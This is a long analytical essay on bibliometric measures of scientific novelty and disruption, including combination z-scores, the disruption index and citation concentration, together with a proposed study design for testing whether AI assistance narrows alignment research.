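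So the studies conflict only on "new finding", which is the least informative of the four tags, since 70% of the papers in the 2019 test had it. The studies also made different comparisons. Bornmann and colleagues compared recommended papers from many journals with one another, while the 2026 study compared tagged papers from one journal, *PLoS ONE*, with untagged papers from the same issue and discipline that had the same number of authors.

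The newer results are also less certain than they look. The researchers matched the papers five times and pooled the results, so each tagged paper appears five times in the analysis. The calculation seems to have treated these copies as separate papers. If it did, the true standard errors are at least roughly 1.7 times the reported ones. None of the results for z would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the new measure's results would be clearly significant for only one of the four tags, "hypothesis". The 2026 study is better described as inconclusive about the older score than as evidence against it.

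### Novelty or interdisciplinarity

The score may detect only whether a paper cites sources from different disciplines. Boyack and Klavans raised this problem in 2014, when they examined how disciplines and individual journals affect the score. The problem arises because swapping references to create the randomized networks can replace a physics reference with one on entomology. Physicists hardly ever cite entomology, so almost any two physics journals will appear together more often in real papers than in the randomized networks.

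In a hypothetical database, chemistry and another equally large field never cite each other. If citations were swapped at random only within each field, a certain pair of chemistry journals would occur 15 times by chance. Swapping across the whole database halves this to 7.5. If the pair actually occurs 10 times, it is unusual for chemists but is scored as conventional. A chemist who joins two distant parts of chemistry gets no credit for novelty, while one who cites a biology journal may get a lot.

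Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested both kinds of score on 230,854 physics articles. They compared the scores with established measures of interdisciplinarity, and with articles linked to Nobel prizes and to milestones chosen by the American Physical Society. The atypicality score overlapped with interdisciplinarity, while counting first-time combinations barely distinguished novel articles from others. They conclude that policymakers should reassess evidence based on either score.

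One reply to this objection is that importing a method from another discipline is a way to be novel, so a valid score should overlap somewhat with interdisciplinarity. Another is that Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1% of the journal pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s had a z-score below zero, so novelty and interdisciplinarity aren't the same.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because every pair in a reference list has occurred at least once. If chance predicts 0.04 occurrences of a pair, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single occurrence gives the pair a z-score of 4.8, which counts as highly conventional. Some of the other 60% of pairs may have been extremely rare pairs like this.

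The experts' tags also don't show whether the measure detects novelty or just a mix of disciplines. In the 2019 test, the measure agreed most closely with the tags for new drug targets, but research on these may draw on more disciplines than other biomedical work. The 2026 study compared papers within disciplines and still found a difference in the expected direction for drug targets, though the study's statistical problems make this weak support. Swapping citations only within a field would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to decide where each field begins and ends.

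Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, found that health science papers that used deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, cited less novel combinations of journals than other papers. They interpret this as researchers using the technique to cope with the growth of knowledge within a domain instead of connecting domains. That interpretation is reasonable, but the work inside each domain could still be highly original. The study also predates the use of language models to choose ideas.

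### Topic clusters in place of journals

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints and forum posts, which have no journal. An analyst would have to sort the cited works into topic clusters, using their text or the citations between them, and count pairs of clusters, such as interpretability and auction theory. Forum posts often link to sources in the text instead of listing references, so the analyst would also have to collect those links.

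The number of clusters can determine the result. A field with 1,000 papers and 30 references per paper has 435,000 pairs of references. With 100 clusters, there are 4,950 possible pairs of clusters, and each would occur nearly 90 times on average. That is enough for a meaningful comparison with chance, but clusters this broad would hide most of the distinctions that alignment researchers care about. With 5,000 clusters, there are 12.5 million possible pairs, and each would occur about 0.03 times on average. Most of the pairs that did occur would then look more common than expected by chance, so hardly any paper would count as novel. Pooling several years would allow finer clusters but make the trend less precise.

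The clusters, like an embedding model, have to stay the same for every year. But clusters based on older literature may put several new topics into one cluster, which would make recent papers look more conventional than they are.

### References that a model suggests

Language models can change a paper's score by changing only its reference list. For example, a paper might have 20 references whose 190 pairs are all more common than expected by chance. Its author asks a model for related work and adds two papers it suggests from a distant field. The list now has 231 pairs, and 40 of them link a new reference to an old one. If all 40 are rarer than expected by chance, they make up 17% of the total, so the 10th percentile falls below zero and the paper is classified as novel instead of conventional.

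AI assistance can also lower the scores. If models mostly recommend famous papers, reference lists will become more alike, even if researchers had settled on their ideas before asking a model for references. As with shared phrasing in abstracts, a rise or fall in the scores would begin when researchers adopt AI assistance and could be mistaken for a real change in ideas.

A partial solution is to ask a sample of researchers which references shaped the idea in their paper, and to calculate the score from those alone. If AI-assisted papers look more conventional on their full reference lists but not on these shorter ones, the references the AI suggested are the likely cause. Researchers may not remember accurately, so it would be better to ask them before they write the paper.

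### Many papers with the same combination

Even if each paper's score is accurate, the scores can fail to show that the whole field is narrowing. Suppose a certain pair of topics would be expected to occur 200 times in a year by chance, with a standard deviation of 14, but it occurs only 50 times, once in each of 50 papers. Its z-score is about −11. If AI assistants then lead another 100 researchers to the same pair, the z-score rises to about −3.6, still well below zero. All 150 papers could count as novel, and the field's share of novel papers would rise because more researchers had chosen the same pair.

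An analyst can detect this by recording the most unusual pair of topics in each paper and calculating the chance that two papers share the same pair, as with repeated ideas. Comparing this chance between AI-assisted and unassisted papers on similar questions would show narrowing better than comparing their average z.

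## The disruption index and later citations

The disruption index uses a paper's references and the later papers that cite it to estimate whether the paper replaced earlier knowledge or added to it. Citation counts are simpler and measure how much attention a paper received. Both measures take years to become informative, and both can change just because researchers write longer reference lists.

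### How the index works

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017, in a study of patents. If a work makes earlier knowledge unnecessary, later authors should cite it and stop citing its sources. If it extends earlier knowledge, they should cite it together with its sources. The index counts three groups of later papers:

- F: papers that cite the work but none of its sources
- B: papers that cite both the work and at least one of its sources
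- R: papers that cite at least one of its sources but not the work

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive). If 60 later papers cite the work but not its sources, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the sources, the score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.20.

Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to scientific papers on a large scale in 2019 and reported that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that both papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (August 2026), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and their finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches. The reported decline mostly predates language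 models, but the dispute over it shows what could go wrong with a similar claim about alignment research.

### Longer reference lists

Suppose the work in the example had cited a few more sources, and R was therefore 320 instead of 120. Its score would be 40/400, or 0.10, although the work is the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that this effect explains the reported decline. They rewrite the index as

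disruption = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The numerator is always between −1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit. In the example, the numerator stays at 0.5 while the denominator grows from 2.5 to 5. As reference lists get longer, R grows faster than F + B, so scores get closer to zero. The average paper in their data cited 9 works in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

Citing a single famous paper can have an even larger effect. Suppose the work had also cited a paper that is cited by ten of the 60 papers in group F and by 10,000 papers not yet counted. F is now 50, B is 30 and R is 10,120, so the score drops from 0.20 to 0.002.

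Longer reference lists also move papers from F to B, because a paper that cites the work is more likely to share at least one source with it. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, measured the combined effect in 47 million papers. The average score falls steeply as the number of references rises, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. They found the same pattern in randomized citation networks, which contain no information about which work replaced which.

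Petersen and colleagues also simulated citation networks. The index fell towards zero when reference lists grew, and the distribution of scores was stable when their length was fixed. A follow-up paper, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024), compares ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with those in PNAS Plus, a longer online format with longer reference lists, and presents this as a near-experiment that supports the same conclusion. I find the comparison less convincing than the simulation, because authors with more complicated studies may have been more likely to choose the longer format.

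They also criticize a comparison that other researchers used to illustrate the index, in which Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. The DNA paper had 6 references and the genome paper had 452.

Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the number of references and other factors in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They found a trend too small to matter, with disruptiveness rising slightly after 2005. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a 2026 inventory of studies, Park, Leahey, Funk and two colleagues point out that this period comes after the steepest part of the reported decline. The adjusted analysis therefore can't show what happened between 1945 and 1990.

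### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In a comment submitted to *Nature* in 2023 and published in August 2026, Vincent Holst and colleagues argue that databases are more likely to be missing references for older papers, so the early decades contain more papers with a false score of 1.

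The Economist reports that the original analysis contained about 970,000 papers with a score of 1, most of them without recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 had some. They say that almost all of the decline disappears when they correct for such errors, though Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more disruptive. The title of their 2024 preprint called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of declining disruptiveness, but the title of their published comment says more cautiously that they "can partially drive" the measured decline.

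The original team replied in *Nature* on the same day. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had already set out their case at length in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. In that paper, they excluded papers without references and found that average disruptiveness in SciSciNet, the public database that Holst and colleagues had used, still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, on their original Web of Science data. The predicted score fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

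They also object to the critics' data. About 20% of the papers they could match were editorials, obituaries, books and other items that seldom cite anything. Such items fell from 40% to 8% of the sample over the period, which could itself lower the share of papers without references. The hand-checked papers also came from SciSciNet. Of the 48 also in the Web of Science, 45 had their references recorded there, and the original study had excluded the other three. So the 93% error rate doesn't apply to the original 970,000 papers. Holst and colleagues say that they reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that their criticism holds there too, but Funk told The Economist that they had done it improperly.

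The reply is strong evidence that papers without any recorded references don't explain the whole decline, but it is less effective against two related problems. First, if a database lists only two of an old paper's eight references, the paper's score can be too high, and removing papers with no recorded references leaves it in the sample. Second, reference lists grew throughout the period, which is Petersen and colleagues' objection.

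Park and colleagues try to control for longer reference lists by comparing the real citation network with randomly rewired ones in which every paper keeps its number of references and citations. Their version of the index, which leaves out R, falls in the real network but stays flat in the rewired ones. But after random rewiring, a paper that cites a work is very unlikely to also cite that work's sources, so B is close to zero and (F − B)/(F + B) stays close to 1 however long the lists are. The flat result in the rewired networks therefore doesn't rule out an effect of longer lists in the real one.

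The percentiles also make the decline look large, because most scores are very close to zero. Park and colleagues calculate that a rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. A small change in citation habits could therefore move papers far up or down the ranking.

### Agreement with expert judgments

The best evidence for the index comes from a 2019 survey that *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) re-analyses. Interviewers gave researchers examples of disruptive and consolidating papers and asked them to name others. The papers named as disruptive averaged 0.21, which is in the top 1% of all papers, and those named as consolidating averaged −0.011. A disruptive paper outscored a consolidating one 83% of the time. However, the researchers chose which papers to name, so the test probably covers clear and well-known cases.

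Huang and Xie instead compared ordinary papers with papers that experts had honoured. The table shows how often the honoured paper had the higher score. Chance alone would give 0.5.

| Honoured papers | Standard index | Huang and Xie's version |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | 0.94 |
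| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.95 |

Their version calculates the index separately for each of a paper's references, as if it were the only reference, and averages the results, so a longer list no longer automatically lowers the score. This version also reverses the finding about teams. Average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Larger teams also scored higher when they kept the standard index but randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length.

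I doubt the right-hand column shows that the new version measures disruption. Suppose one of a paper's sources has 90 citations from papers that don't cite the paper. If the paper has 10 citations, none of them shared with the source, its score for that source is 10/100, or 0.10. With 1,000 citations, again none shared, it would be 1,000/1,090, or 0.92. Prize-winning papers have many citations, so a measure of how heavily researchers cite a paper compared with its sources would also pick them out. Huang and Xie checked that the number of references alone can't pick out the honoured papers, but the number of citations is the more likely explanation.

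Honoured papers aren't necessarily disruptive, either. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs in which virtually all built on earlier work instead of overturning it. If that is right, a valid disruption index could give many prize-winning papers low scores. The survey is the more relevant test because it asked about disruption directly.

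Changes to the formula matter too. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) tested several versions against a list of milestone papers chosen by the editors of a physics journal. A variant introduced in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) performed best, ahead of the original index. It puts a later paper in group B only if that paper cites at least five of the work's sources. Few studies have tested whether disruption scores predict anything. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) found only one, and it tested a related measure of originality.

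A paper can also score high without replacing anything. Newig and colleagues argue that high scores may often reflect "pseudo-novelty" or the fragmentation of a field. For example, if an author renames an old technique and doesn't cite its source, the calculation leaves that source out, and later papers that cite both works count as citing only the new one.

### What remains of the decline

The average score has fallen in many large data sets. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. Many of the studies use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so they are not 105 independent pieces of evidence. Some don't use citations and instead analyse the text of patents, the features of cars and mobile phones, or Brazilian dance music. Longer reference lists can't affect their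 results, but most of them aren't about scientific papers.

The number of highly disruptive papers also seems to have been stable. Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) reported this about the original study, and a study in the inventory found the same in 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020. In that study, the share of papers with a score above zero fell from almost 50% to under 20%. There may therefore be as many disruptive papers as before, but many more papers that build on existing work.

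I think the measured decline between 1945 and about 1990 is probably partly real, because the average falls even without the papers that lack references. But nobody has convincingly separated a change in science from a change in how scientists cite. Whether the average has risen or fallen since the mid-1990s depends on the method. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) sensibly proposes handling such choices by running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. It applies this approach to the dispute about team size.

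The trend in one field can also differ from the trend in science as a whole. In one study, AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while in another, AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. Neither result is much evidence about alignment research, which has its own topics and citation habits.

### Citation counts

Differences in raw citation counts don't always reflect differences in usefulness, because the counts also depend on the size of the field, its citation habits and the year. According to Petersen and colleagues, the median number of citations a paper received within five years rose from 2 in the 1980s to 9 by the 2000s.

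The usual solution is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

normalized citations = citations / average citations of papers from the same field and year

A 2022 paper with 30 citations, in a field where that year's papers average 20, scores 1.5. A 2025 paper with 12 citations scores 3 if the average for its year is 4. Dividing by the average makes papers of different ages comparable, but the score depends on which papers count as the field. A paper on interpretability could score 3 compared with all of computer science and 0.8 compared with other interpretability papers.

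Normalized citations, like the percentiles in the study of grant proposals, can't show a trend across the whole field, because their average is 1 in every year. An analyst can still use them to compare AI-assisted papers with unassisted ones.

Novel papers may also get their citations late. In the 2017 paper that proposed the score for first-time journal pairs, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan warned users of citation metrics about a bias against novelty. Zhao and Zhang cite the paper for the explanation that a field needs time to change its paradigm. Suppose a familiar idea gets 10 citations a year for two years and then 2 a year for the next eight, while a novel idea gets 1 a year and then 8 a year over the same periods. The familiar idea leads by 20 to 2 after two years but trails by 36 to 66 after ten. If AI assistance makes ideas more conventional, that could make the assisted papers look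 more successful in a comparison after two years.

Citations also measure popularity as much as merit. Researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a work with many citations tends to attract more. A paper on a crowded topic also has more researchers who might cite it. Tang and Yang's citation score, which gives an AI-generated idea the average score of similar human papers, therefore mostly measures how popular those papers are.

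### Level and concentration

The average number of citations (the level) and the way citations are distributed across works (the concentration) can change independently. One measure of concentration is

concentration = Σ s_i²

where s_i is the share of all citations that go to work i. This is the match chance for repeated ideas, applied to citations, and one divided by it gives an effective number of cited works.

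Suppose ten papers receive 10 citations each. Each paper's share is 0.1, so the concentration is 0.10 and the effective number is 10. The next year, one paper receives 110 citations and the others still receive 10 each. The average doubles from 10 to 20, but the concentration rises to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or 0.325, and the effective number drops to about 3. Someone who looked only at the average would see that the field's work was attracting more attention but miss that the whole increase went to one paper.

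Concentration is more relevant to narrowing than the level is, since a field that converges on one approach will probably cite fewer works. But concentration can also rise because researchers studying many different questions start using the same benchmark or model and cite the paper that introduced it. An analyst could reduce this problem by leaving out citations to datasets, software and models. How the citing papers relate to one another also matters, because concentration can be high whether or not they build on each other's results. Hao and colleagues tried to measure this relationship with their engagement score.

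### Alignment research

Studies of disruption often count citations over five years, so a paper on Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated researchers would get its score in 2031. Huang and Xie excluded everything published from 2020 onwards because those papers hadn't yet collected enough citations. The same cutoff would exclude nearly all the alignment research that anyone could have done with help from a capable language model.

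A one-year window is possible, but it makes the scores very noisy. If a paper has four citations and we ignore R, the index can take only five values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. One citing author who adds a single shared reference can therefore change the score by 0.5. Averaging over thousands of papers would reduce this noise, but alignment research has fewer papers. The window also has to be the same for every paper. A Nature referee for the 2023 decline paper cited an earlier article by Bornmann and Tekles, *Disruption index depends on length of citation window*.

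Peer reviewers' scores don't seem to predict how disruptive a paper will be. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found almost no correlation between reviewers' average scores and later disruptiveness in submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. It used a different disruptiveness score called EDM, which averaged 0.760 for the 8,586 accepted papers and 0.762 for the 13,716 rejected ones. Either the reviewers couldn't foresee which papers would be disruptive, or EDM doesn't measure what they value.

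Forum posts would recreate the problem of missing references. Suppose 20% of alignment works in one year are posts with no formal references, each cited at least once and therefore scoring 1, and that all other works average 0.02. The overall average is then 0.216. If researchers later publish more formally and such posts fall to 10% of the total, the average drops to 0.118. The change in publishing habits would make disruption appear to have almost halved. Requiring at least five references, as Huang and Xie do, would prevent this but would exclude many of the posts. Counting each post's links as references would be better.

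Even with perfect data, a paper can have a high disruption score while its field narrows. Suppose alignment researchers use five methods to detect deception, and a new paper cites all five and proposes a sixth. If nearly everyone adopts the new method and stops citing the others, the paper will have a high disruption score, and the field will have gone from five approaches to one. A field in which many groups extend different lines of work can be very diverse even if all its papers have low scores.

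A fall in average disruption is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a field has 100 papers, ten of them disruptive. If AI assistance adds 900 incremental papers, the disruptive share drops from 10% to 1%. The field hasn't lost any new directions, though researchers may find them harder to notice.

### How language models could change citations

References suggested by language models can distort citation metrics as well as scores for unusual combinations. A model could easily favour famous papers because they appear more often in its training data, and a search tool that ranks results by citations would reinforce this. Suppose that 100 papers each cite 30 works, and that these citations are spread evenly over 1,000 works, giving a concentration of 0.001. Each author then asks a model for more references and adds five, all from the ten best-known works, without changing the ideas in the paper.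 The concentration triples to 0.003, and the effective number of cited works falls from 1,000 to about 330.

The disruption index would probably fall as well, since famous sources have a large R. An analyst who compared these papers with unassisted ones might conclude that AI assistance had made research more concentrated and less disruptive. Randomly deleting references until both groups have lists of similar length, as Huang and Xie did for teams, would remove only part of this effect, because the assisted papers would still cite a larger share of famous works.

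Models can also add invalid references. *GhostCite* (2026) investigates invalid citations and includes a survey of how researchers use AI and check their references, with 94 valid responses. No database can match a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, so unlike a reference to a famous paper, it adds nothing to B or R. A paper whose references were all invented would look like one with no references and could score 1. Research on invalid references doesn't show which real papers models prefer.

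An analyst could test this directly by removing the references from recent alignment papers and asking a model to suggest the same number of sources for each from the literature that existed at the time. The analyst could then compare the suggestions with the original lists by normalized citations, age and concentration. The papers should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may reproduce lists it was trained on. Running the test with and without a search tool would help show whether any preference for famous work comes from the model's training or from how the tool ranks its results.

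## Designing a test for narrowing in alignment research

Citation measures take years to become informative, and text distances change with phrasing, so a test for narrowing should compare the ideas themselves. It could measure the share of papers whose idea nearly duplicates an earlier one, or the number of distinct research questions and method families. The analyst also has to decide which work to include, find out who used AI and for what, and estimate what the field would look like without AI. Mistakes in these steps can easily matter as much as the choice of metric.

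### Assembling the corpus

Alignment researchers publish in several kinds of places, and each leaves something out.

| Source | What it adds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Peer-reviewed work with abstracts and reference lists | Rejected papers and the most recent work |
| Preprints | Recent work, including papers that conferences rejected | Ideas that nobody wrote up as a paper |
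| Forum posts | Early ideas, criticism and some failed attempts | Standard abstracts and reference lists |
| Laboratory reports | Work by companies on their own models | Whatever the companies keep private |
| Unpublished run logs | Ideas that agents tried and dropped | Work by anyone who doesn't share their logs |

Combining the sources creates false duplicates. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) left out preprints partly because many authors post a paper online while a conference is considering it. Suppose a field produces 1,000 different ideas, and 50 of them appear both as a preprint and as a conference paper. An analyst counting duplicates would find that 50 of the 1,050 documents, almost 5%, repeat an earlier one. Before counting, the analyst therefore has to link all versions of a work, including any forum post that announced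 it, and date the idea by the earliest version.

Ideas from run logs can far outnumber those from all other sources. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment alone produced 1,601 methods, about twice the number of research outputs in a review of the whole field's work for a year. It makes more sense to analyse logs separately, mainly to see which ideas agents dropped.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, point out that many ideas in the field appeared only in blog posts and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work. They expected this to make reinvention more likely. Some duplication is therefore normal in this field and is not evidence of an effect of AI assistance.

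The number of publications is also a poor guide to how much effort an approach receives. The 2025 review of technical AI safety by Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by optimizing their output. It lists only 18 outputs on iterative alignment during pre-training and post-training, compared with 44 on sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activations into interpretable features. If companies stopped publishing on iterative alignment, the literature would look more or less varied even if nobody changed projects.

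### Existing maps of the field

A test can start from the collections of AI safety papers that several groups have already made. For the largest, Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords. Those keywords include "reward hacking" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction), but also "testing" and "validation", so "safety" here is much broader than alignment. The collection lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences.

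A keyword search selected candidate papers, and a language model then filtered them. In a test on 75 safety papers and 75 unrelated ones, the keywords caught 68 of the safety papers but also 31 of the unrelated ones. The language model removed most such mistakes, and two human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. But it was given only papers that had passed the keyword search, so it couldn't recover the 9% of safety papers that the keywords missed. The true share missed is probably larger, because the 75 safety papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. A paper that introduces a new idea under a new name is especially likely to be missing, which would make recent work look less varied than it is.

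*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a topic that many alignment researchers would consider outside their field. The review leaves out the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, and covers only some preprints.

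The same two researchers later built a larger map in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They added papers from 35 organizations and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers, and compared these with a similar number of ethics papers. The average similarity between the embeddings of the safety and ethics papers has risen over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI tools may be causing the recent part of this rise by making scientific writing more uniform.

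Safety papers would move closer to ethics papers if safety researchers added new subjects, such as discrimination or governance, to their old ones. That would make safety research more varied, so finding that the papers moved closer isn't evidence of narrowing within alignment research, even if style explains none of the change.

Arb Research's review is the closest thing to a list of alignment approaches. It sorts work from December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 research agendas and draws on preprints, forum posts and social media. It contains about 800 links, compared with about 300 in the 2024 edition. This 167% increase probably overstates the field's growth, which Arb Research estimates at around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would account for only about 60 of the 500 extra links, and Arb Research acknowledges that it also searched harder.

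The list can provide a rough baseline for diversity. Excluding the sections on individual companies, it has 772 outputs under 74 lowest-level headings. Two outputs drawn at random have a 2.3% chance of falling under the same heading. Merging the 12 headings for evaluations of models into one would raise that chance to 7.0%. The headings change between editions, so comparing one year's figure with the next would mostly measure the reorganization. The analyst has to sort the work from every year under the same list of headings.

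An agenda is also an awkward unit, because Arb Research groups work into agendas by shared methods, shared aims or the people involved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 categories separate questions from methods better. Their 56 categories of safety risk roughly correspond to research questions, and their 70 categories of mitigation strategy roughly correspond to methods. However, one person assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the labels independently. Having two people each re-sort all 1,780 safety papers, at five minutes a paper, would take about 300 hours in total.

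Arb Research tried to automate this kind of sorting with clustering, but found that it "wasn't very good". It also had a language model assign links to agendas, found systematic omissions, and ended up checking and reclassifying the links by hand.

### Identifying AI assistance

Disclosure statements are the easiest evidence of AI use to collect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 paper has a fairly detailed one. The tasks they gave to AI tools include code generation, data cleaning, data analysis, visualization and proofreading, so their research counts as AI-assisted. But the statement doesn't mention help with choosing the research question, so the paper is weak evidence about whether AI changes which questions people ask. A statement that says only "we used AI tools" is even less informative.

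Many authors may use AI without disclosing it. Suppose 60% of papers are AI-assisted and a third of those disclose it. The analyst would compare the 20% of papers with a disclosure to the other 80%, half of which are also AI-assisted. If AI assistance raises the share of near-duplicates from 10% to 15%, the rates in the two groups would be 15% and 12.5%, so the measured difference would be 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.

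Excess vocabulary is a second kind of evidence. Language models overuse certain words, so the analyst compares the frequency of those words with a projection of the trend from before these models. If 20% of abstracts contain at least one of the words and the projection is 5%, language models have probably changed the wording of at least 15% of abstracts. The true share of AI-assisted abstracts may be much higher, because many contain none of the words.

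This method works better for estimating a field's total AI use than for labelling individual papers. Suppose half of all papers in the example are AI-assisted. Then 35% of the assisted abstracts and 5% of the others must contain one of the words to produce the observed 20%. About 88% of the flagged papers would be AI-assisted, but so would 41% of the unflagged ones. Comparing flagged with unflagged papers would therefore show less than half of the true difference between assisted and unassisted papers.

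The words are also a sign of help with writing rather than help with ideas. A researcher who asks a model for a project but writes the paper alone would be counted as unassisted, while one who only has a model polish the abstract of an original project would be counted as assisted. Selecting papers by shared vocabulary can also make their embeddings look more similar, as may have happened in Hao and colleagues' study.

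Studies that classify papers by content suggest what errors to expect. Roytburg and Miller's keywords wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers as safety papers. Hao and colleagues' trained classifier did much better at finding papers that use AI methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model judge how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. On 272 papers, its agreement with human judgments (Cohen's kappa) was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for combination. It is probably harder to tell whether a model suggested a paper's idea, because the text may contain no trace of it.

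Tool logs would be much better evidence, because they can show whether a researcher asked for project ideas, code or proofreading, and when. But companies and researchers have good reasons to keep them private, and those who share them may not be typical. Logs also can't show whether the researcher followed a suggestion. A practical substitute is a short questionnaire at the start of a project, with separate questions about help with the question, the method, the experiments and the writing. Even if nearly everyone used AI for something, the analyst could compare people who had help choosing the question with those who had help only with code.

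### Choosing a comparison

The simplest comparison is between the field's earlier trend, extended forward, and what happened after researchers adopted AI. If the share of near-duplicates had been rising by half a percentage point a year, a faster rise after adoption would suggest that AI had an effect, though this comparison alone can't rule out other causes.

Comparing AI users with contemporaries who don't use AI controls for changes that affect everyone. But this comparison alone can't separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the two groups, since early adopters may always have preferred crowded topics.

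Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change among researchers who adopted AI and subtracts the change among those who didn't over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the shares of near-duplicates are as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who adopted AI | 8% | 15% | +7 points |
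| Researchers who did not | 7% | 10% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The groups' different starting levels don't matter as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but the analyst can check whether the two groups moved in parallel for several years before anyone had capable language models. If they didn't, the estimate isn't credible.

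Even if past trends were parallel, a researcher might start using AI at the same time as moving to a fast-growing topic, where agents are most useful and duplicates are most common. The effect of the topic would then look like an effect of AI.

Researchers who don't use AI can also be affected by it, because they read the same papers and attend the same meetings as those who do. Suppose 2 of the 3 points in the second row came from following topics that AI users had made popular. The true effect on adopters would then be 6 points instead of 4. If everyone else followed AI users completely, the estimated effect could be zero even if the field had narrowed a great deal.

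Following the same researchers over time would be best, but few have published enough. Of the 9,634 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data who wrote only on safety, just 1,233 had at least two papers. Some of those will have published all their papers before they adopted AI, or all of them afterwards. Comparing group averages keeps more authors in the analysis, but each group's members change as new people arrive.

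A similar field whose researchers use AI less can serve as the comparison. AI ethics is an obvious candidate, and ideas may spread relatively slowly between it and safety research, since Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links joined people within the same community. But ethics researchers use language models too, so the comparison works only if the timing or amount of their use clearly differs from that of safety researchers. The comparison would be harder still if safety researchers were moving towards ethics topics, which is one reading of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results.

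An experiment would avoid many of these difficulties. For example, a training programme could randomly choose half of its participants to receive AI help with choosing a project, then compare how varied the two halves' proposals are. With random assignment, any earlier differences between the groups would be due to chance. The experiment would measure AI's effect on newcomers' proposals, which may differ from its effect on those of established researchers. Participants would have to avoid discussing their ideas until they had submitted them.

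### Rival causes

As a field grows, a larger share of its papers can have near-duplicates even if research isn't narrowing. Suppose any two papers have a 0.02% chance of containing nearly the same idea. About 9.5% of papers would have a near-duplicate in a field of 500 papers, and about 14.8% would in a field of 800, even if researchers chose ideas in the same way. A field growing by 20% a year would go from 500 papers to 800 in less than three years. Comparing every paper with the same number of randomly chosen others removes this effect.

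Funding and hiring can also narrow a field. If a large funder announces a programme on deception, many researchers will write similar proposals whether or not they use AI. New researchers often start with their mentors' topics, so a wave of hiring at a few groups could have the same effect. An analyst can compare AI users and non-users with the same funder, or repeat the analysis with only the researchers who were already in the field. If the apparent effect of AI disappears, funding or hiring is the more likely explanation.

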